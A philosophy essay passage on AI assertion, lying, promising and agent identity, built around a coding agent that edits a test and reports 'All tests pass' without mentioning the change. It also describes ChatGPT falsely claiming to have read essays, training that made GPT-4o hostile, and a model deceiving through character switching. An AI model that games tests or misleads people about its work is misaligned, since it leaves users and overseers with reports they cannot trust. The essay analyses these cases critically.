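Stone and Stojnić claim only that the *sentences* are meaningful. Whether the system means anything by them is a separate question, and keeping the two apart helps us criticize what it says. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it hadn't opened and, when she grew suspicious, replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." We can call that sentence false without first deciding whether ChatGPT was trying to tell her anything.

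### "All tests pass"

The coding agent's sentence was true, at least in its ordinary meaning. If it was a **mere output**, then nobody told the programmer anything, and she read the sentence as she might read a gauge. This description is right only if the agent was not trying to influence what she believed or otherwise committing itself to the truth of the sentence. Frankish, who holds that a model only makes moves in the chat game, would accept something like this description.

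An **assertion** requires more. On a Gricean account, the agent must have intended the programmer to believe that the suite passes, and to believe it partly because she recognised that intention. Other philosophers think that asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth, and so having to defend or withdraw the claim when challenged. The agent can do some of this, since it can run the suite again and correct its report. But its corrections would need to follow the test results, and not just be fluent. When Guinzburg confronted ChatGPT, for example, it admitted that it hadn't read one of her essays, but falsely implied that it had read others.

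To **lie**, in the usual sense, is to assert what one believes to be false in order to deceive someone. But if the agent had any beliefs, its report was probably sincere. "I have repaired every fault" would more plausibly be a lie, since the record contained evidence against it. We would still have to show that the agent had taken in that evidence and was trying to deceive the programmer.

The coding agent might instead have been indifferent to the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater deny that ChatGPT lies when it makes false claims, and call what it does "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt, as quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, says that a bullshitter intends neither to report the truth nor to conceal it, and hides his lack of interest in it. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise this metaphor along with "hallucination"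 and "confabulation", and warn that metaphors can fail to improve our understanding. We can test for indifference, at least in the coding agent. If it writes "All tests pass" even when the test program reports a failure, the description fits. If its report depends on the test results, it isn't indifferent to whether the tests pass, though it may still not care whether the program works.

The remaining possibility is that the report was **misleading**. A cooperative speaker would have mentioned the changed test, so the programmer will assume that no test was changed. The report could mislead her by accident, but the agent misled her intentionally only if it represented what she would conclude and left out the edit so that she would conclude it.

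We could look for such an intention by having the agent report to two readers, only one of whom already knows that it changed the expected total. The agent would know which reader that is.

| What the agent is doing | Reader who knows of the edit | Reader who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to inform | Needn't mention it | Mentions it |
| Trying to mislead | Can mention it freely | Leaves it out |
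| Writing without regard to the reader | Same report | Same report |

If the agent repeatedly gave the missing information only to the reader who already knew it, that would be strong evidence that it was trying to deceive the other one. If both readers got the same short report, the agent may have learned to report only the suite's result. In that case, the programmer was misled only because she reasonably expected more from the report than the agent had put into it.

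### Questions and promises

Asking a question normally involves wanting an answer, so we can learn a lot from what an agent does next. If it writes "May I change the expected total?", waits for a reply, and goes back to the code when told "no", it has done what people do when they ask. If it makes the edit before the programmer can reply, the question mark is weak evidence that it was asking. ChatGPT offered to write Guinzburg a letter she hadn't asked for. Stone and Stojnić suspect that such offers serve to keep people using the product, and would object to them even if everything ChatGPT said were true.

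Promising is more demanding because it concerns what the speaker will do later. Suppose the coding agent writes, "I'll check with you before I change any more tests." For the rest of the run, the sentence stays in the record and may affect what the agent does. The next day, the programmer starts a new run without that record, and the agent changes another test without asking. A person who fails to keep a promise because she forgot it has still broken it. It isn't clear that anyone has broken a promise here, because we don't yet know whether what changed the test is the same thing that made the promise.

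## Which thing is the agent

Whether today's edit breaks yesterday's promise depends on what the "I" in "I'll check with you" refers to. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that a chat window suggests a single speaker by showing one name and one "I". Behind the window there may be several calls to different models, stored memories, safety filters and a program that chooses tools. The paper warns that a speaking role isn't necessarily something that has mental states.

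But beliefs and intentions need an owner, because a belief and a desire explain an action only if the same thing has both. If you want milk and I believe the shop sells it, neither of us has a reason to go there. So the desire and the belief behind the edit to the invoice test must belong to a single thing. There are at least six candidates:

| Candidate | What it would imply for the coding agent |
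|---|---|
| The weights | One agent edited the test while doing thousands of other jobs |
| A running copy of the model | The agent is whatever hardware computed the step, and different hardware may have computed the promise |
| One run | The agent began with the instruction and ended with the report |
| The model with its scaffold | The agent includes the software that changed the file, and lasts as long as its notes and tools do |
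| The character | The helpful assistant in the text made the edit, for the assistant's reasons |
| A group | If several agents shared the job, the edit may have been the team's |

### The same model for two clients

Suppose a shop and its supplier disagree about an invoice, and each has an agent built on the same model handle the dispute. The shop's agent looks for charges to dispute, and the supplier's agent defends every one of them. If the model's weights are the agent, one agent wants the shop both to pay less and to pay more.

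The weights may have a single, more general desire to help whoever is asking, just as an interpreter at a meeting can work for both sides without contradicting herself. But the interpreter hears what both sides say, while nothing passes between the two runs. If the shop tells its agent the most it will pay, the supplier's agent can't use that figure. We need both a desire and a belief to explain an offer, and the belief about the figure doesn't belong to the weights, even if the general desire does.

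In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe why Chalmers also rejects the model as a candidate. A model is an abstract object that might never run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different settings for any one description to fit. A running copy is no better a candidate, because one chip can serve the shop and the supplier at the same moment, and successive steps of the shop's run may take place in New York, Texas and California.

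Chalmers asks what we are talking to when we talk to a language model, without assuming that it has a mind. He looks for a single system that actually reads the messages, writes the replies and lasts as long as the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and match those our theory attributes to it. A single run of the model meets these requirements better than the weights or the hardware. The shop's run apparently wants a lower price and knows the shop's limit, and it makes the offers.

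### A different model takes over

Some products switch between models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers thinks the interlocutor can survive the switch, so he identifies it with a "thread". In the definition Congdon quotes, a thread is a chain of model instances in which each new instance receives the conversation so far as its context. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which one body has two separate sets of memories. Anyone who thinks, as Chalmers is inclined to, that each set belongs to a different person will find it natural to identify the interlocutor with a thread.

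Beckmann and Butlin disagree, and think a new model brings a new mind. As a model reads, it stores a record of its computations for each token and uses it to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the 101st token draws on the 100 before it through eight channels in each layer. That makes 8 × 80 × 100, or 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these links carry states that resemble intentions, such as the plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit". A different model can't use this record. It has to read the words again and compute its own, so if it took over the line after "His hunger", it might continue "grew into a lifelong habit" instead of ending with "rabbit".

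The same figures are meant as a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that even a conversation with one model contains no lasting speaker. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and that this is too little. The 64,000 links are weaker evidence against him than they seem, because anyone with the text and the weights can recompute them almost exactly. Data centres routinely do this when they move a conversation to another machine, and Beckmann and Butlin allow that the same individual may survive the move. If it does, the text and the weights were enough to preserve it, and the remaining dispute is whether that should count as survival.

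Agents often hand over much less than a transcript. Suppose the model working on the invoice program stops, and another company's model continues from the notes file alone. The thread has ended by Chalmers's definition, since the new model never received the conversation, but the scaffold remains, with its notes, tools and unfinished task.

If the notes include the instruction "Ask before changing any more tests" and the new model asks, it has kept a promise that it didn't make. Similarly, when someone takes over a client from a colleague and honours what the colleague agreed, the client says that the firm kept its word. The best owner of such a promise seems to be the model and scaffold together, with the scaffold in the role of the firm. If the scaffold didn't store the promise, it doesn't play that role, and the old and new models are like two employees with no firm connecting them.

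Goals can also pass between models, as when newer models inherited GPT-4o mini's drift along with its record. A plan that exists only in the activations, like the one for "rabbit", can't be passed on this way. Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal by Jones and others that we may count language models at different levels in different contexts. This seems right for the coding agent, as long as we take the belief and the desire from the same level when we explain a single edit.

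### A new agent for every session

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent, which deals with the case of the shop and the supplier. They also distinguish the model from the chatbot built on it. They think that questions about representation concern the model first, while questions about tendencies to act concern the chatbot. A session of the chatbot could then have aims that the model as a whole lacks.

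If we count each session as a new agent, we lose useful explanations across sessions. If an agent edited a test on Monday, we have good reason to expect Tuesday's agent to do the same in a similar case, although we can normally infer little about one stranger from another's behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Goldstein and Harvey Lederman on this kind of problem. An interpretationist should look for things whose behaviour we can predict from a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Counting a new agent for every session may divide it too finely.

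A defender can say that the sessions are alike because they share weights, as siblings are alike because they share an upbringing. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares this likeness to musical style. Experienced listeners can recognise an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour, but a good imitator could have played it. The style is real and lets us predict how a solo will go, but it isn't an individual that appears at different concerts. The comparison shows only that two runs could likewise have the same character without being the same agent, because Loi hasn't tested whether people can recognise Claude's manner once its name and favourite phrases are removed.

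The view has an awkward consequence for responsibility. If a programmer complains on Tuesday about Monday's edit, the agent that receives the complaint didn't make the edit. It can apologise only as a new employee apologises for a predecessor. If Monday's agent promised to do better, the agent that made that promise no longer exists.

### Two characters in one text

Dividing the system into runs doesn't help when one run contains two points of view. For example, in *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a Claude model that had only been through pretraining the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model added that David had been seeking the same job for months without Linda knowing, and that he gave her a lukewarm reference.

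It is more natural to say that the run represents the attitudes of two characters, as a novelist does, than that it has those attitudes itself. If it had every attitude in the text, it would both know and not know about David's ambition. David wants the job only in the story. But the helpful assistant that reports on the invoice program is also a character in a text that the model continues, so we need a reason to treat it differently from David.

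*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that such characters can really have minds. It starts with two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, whose characters have many of the marks of a mind by an interpretationist's standards. It argues that a chatbot's character likewise emerges from the exchange between the model and the user. It also suggests that a character might survive a switch to another model with similar enough dispositions. If so, the assistant could keep its own promise after a handover. But this view has difficulty denying David a mind too, since beliefs and desires predict what he does in the story very well.

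Beckmann and Butlin look inside the model for a difference between the assistant and a character like David. They report a study by Lu and others, who had three open models answer questions in 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. A few directions captured most of the variation, with four accounting for 70 per cent of it in Gemma 2 27B. The main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon, and the ordinary assistant was near the teachers. So the assistant seems to be a stable region that a model returns to, while a character like David may be a brief invention.

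This gives Beckmann and Butlin two more candidates for the agent. One is the part of a single run in which the model keeps to one such character. The other is the character across all the model's runs, which would again make the shop's assistant and the supplier's assistant one mind and bring back all the problems of the two clients. They don't claim to have settled which candidate is right.

Their survey also includes a result from Gilg and others, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. With the ordinary assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but the reading for phishing was high when the model had adopted an "evil" character. A probe that seems to show what the coding agent wants may therefore show only what its current character wants.

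### Role play with real effects

The best-known account of these characters comes from Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind and Imperial College London. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes that a chatbot plays a part. On this view, we can say that it "knows" or "wants" something without attributing to it human characteristics it lacks. If the chatbot says it wants to survive, the character it is playing wants to survive, in the way that Hamlet wants revenge.

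The comparison with an actor is only approximate, because an actor knows from the start who he is playing. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, holds that a model plays at once all the characters that fit the conversation so far. Each randomly chosen token rules some of them out, and a user who goes back to an earlier point can get a different character.

Just before the edit, the coding agent's record might have fitted both a conscientious assistant about to admit defeat and a careless one about to change the test. If Shanahan is right, it would be a mistake to ask which one the agent had been all along. The character's apparent aims can be less definite than a person's, and the edit may have helped to make them definite rather than revealing them.

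An obvious objection is that playing a part has real effects when the player can use tools. If an actor playing a thief leaves the theatre with a spectator's wallet, he can't excuse himself by saying that only the character stole it. Likewise, the test file really changed, so the change wasn't just part of a performance.

Shanahan largely accepts this. When an agent with tools plays an assistant that makes plans and carries them out, "Real emails are sent, real items are purchased." In this narrow context, he says, little separates role play from the real thing, and the agent fulfils its intentions and meets its goals. He takes a similar view of belief. A simple chatbot can't check its words against the world, but tools increasingly let a system do so, which makes talk of its beliefs more literal. The coding agent is such a system because it runs the tests before reporting on them.

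But he says the agent's goals don't reflect any needs or desires of its own, because it has none, "not even a desire to help the user". In his view, a wish to survive would still be mere role play, since the agent has no body, personal history or memory of its own life, and so no self to preserve.

This leaves the agent with intentions but no desires, which is hard to reconcile with the standard account of action. If the agent intended to make the suite pass, something must have made that worth doing. Shanahan could say that the programmer's desire did, but she had no desire for the edit. He also grants that a longer life and a lasting memory might justify talk of needs, desires and selfhood. A coding agent that keeps notes from month to month has a little of both, so by his own standard the line between intentions and desires may already be less sharp than it was in 2024.

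### How training shapes the character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use the idea of a character to predict the effects of training. In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They say we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the reply it contains, because training makes the Assistant more like that character.

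This explains some puzzling results. Beckmann and Butlin report that after researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, it gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers. According to Marks and colleagues, someone who slips faults into a program unasked is probably malicious or careless, so the training made the Assistant more like such a person. Training on the same code does not have this effect when the user's message asks for insecure code, because writing it on request does not suggest malice or carelessness, just as praising a child for playing a bully in a school play does not teach the child to bully.

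If this is right, rewarding a coding agent for changing tests would make the Assistant more like someone who cheats, unless the instructions permitted the changes. The effect might show in work that has nothing to do with tests.

Wang and others found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that strongly controls the hostile behaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. So the later training seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model could already portray.

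Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's psychology explains everything an AI system does. On one extreme view, the model is an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism with no personality chooses between characters.

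In one relevant experiment of theirs, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks it got. Heads meant a calculation about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off at "it came up", and the model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the version from before later training gave each result about the same probability.

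The model was completing the *user's* words, so the preference isn't confined to the Assistant's lines. The model itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may affect other text the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which. Either way, we can't cleanly separate the character from the rest of what the model does and assign the preference to the character alone.

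They also show how a system could deceive people even if none of its characters does. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob's denial would be sincere. A coding agent could likewise edit the test in one character and report on it in another that doesn't take the edit into account. Neither character would intend to mislead the programmer. If training had favoured the switch because it led to satisfied users, we would have to look for the source of the deception in the weights.

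### Agents that work together

The coding agent worked alone, but many systems now divide a job among several agents that send each other messages. In his essay *Shared Intention* (1993), Bratman explained what it takes for two people to intend something together, such as painting a house. Roughly, there are three conditions:

1. Each intends that *they* paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
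3. All this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Two people can share an intention to paint a house without having identical plans. One may want to buy cheap paint and the other to start at the back. But if one intends to paint the house red all over and the other blue all over, and neither will compromise, they don't share an intention to paint it.

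Two coding agents could meet these conditions. If one writes "I'll take the rounding function if you take the tax table" on a board that both can read, and the other agrees there, both can see that they have agreed. This leaves open whether each is committed to the joint result. If the second agent is committed, it should offer help or adjust its own plan when the first gets stuck. If it just finishes the tax table and stops, it may have intended only to do its own part.

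Agents can have the same aim without acting together. The philosopher John Searle gave the example of people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been like them, since far more wanted information about the scorer than gave helping others as a reason.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group is an agent in its own right. They require that the group have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both to make the world match the second. A company with accounts, a budget and a board can meet these conditions regardless of what its employees privately think.

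Such a group can even make a decision that every member opposes. Imagine three agents deciding whether to change the invoice test. They agree that they should change it only if the old figure is a mistake, the rules allow agents to correct tests, and no other program relies on the figure.

| | Figure is a mistake | Rules allow it | Nothing relies on it | Change the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
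| Second agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee consistent answers if it treats all members and all questions alike and settles each question only by what the members think about it. To guarantee consistency, a group must give up one of these features. For example, it could vote on the three conditions and derive its decision from the results. The scaffold would then count the votes and change the test, although all three agents were against it.

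Whether the group intended the change depends on which account we use. On Bratman's account, the members had no shared intention to change the test, because no member intended that they change it. At most, they shared an intention to abide by the votes. On List and Pettit's account, the group could have intended the change if it works as an agent more generally. It would have to check that the change had the desired result, for instance, and take account of it in later decisions, which a script that counts votes once and then shuts down doesn't do.

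### Whose deed it is

People built the agent and set it to work, but they didn't intentionally do everything it did, even if a customer who receives a wrong invoice may see the agent as only their tool. If the programmer had told the agent to replace 107.10 with 107.09, the edit would have been hers as surely as if she had typed it. But she intentionally had the agent work on her program without intentionally changing the test, because she asked only for the suite to pass and didn't know about the edit.

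The developer's position depends on what it knew. If it rewarded a model for passing tests and had seen earlier models tamper with them, it resembles Anscombe's man who keeps pumping water after he learns that the water is poisoned. He doesn't aim at the poisoning, but he can't claim that it surprised him.

The law can often judge such cases without deciding whether the agent has intentions. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make this argument in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people could escape liability by leaving things to a program. They would therefore apply objective standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use these programs. The law already applies such standards when it requires reasonable care, presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences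 of what they do, or makes someone pay for harm regardless of fault. In the invoice case, a court could ask whether a careful firm would let an agent change tests without anyone reviewing the changes.

This works well for harm caused by carelessness, but less well for wrongs such as fraud, which ordinarily involve an intention to deceive. If the agent's report misled a customer and no human meant it to, a court could still make the firm compensate him, but it may be false to call the firm a fraudster.

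Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that holding people liable for what AI agents do is necessary but won't be enough. They imagine an assistant that offers to speed up a home internet connection. It creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility. The law first has to connect each act to a person, which they call the problem of "thin" identity. It also has to identify the agents as distinct, lasting things with their own goals, which they call the problem of "thick" identity, because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever made the decision.

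One proposal is for a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems, with its own money and computing power. It would act only through a digital certificate, so that anyone could trace an act to the company and its owners. Its AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources. Companies that shared control with the wrong systems would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents with stable aims.

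The first part of this argument assumes that the managers already have fairly stable goals, which is one of the points in dispute. The second part needs only competition, though competition may take a long time to remove a badly run company, and the company could do a lot of harm before then. The proposal does give the programmer someone to hold to the promise about her tests. If the agent had signed the promise with the company's certificate, it would bind the company, whichever model was running the next morning.
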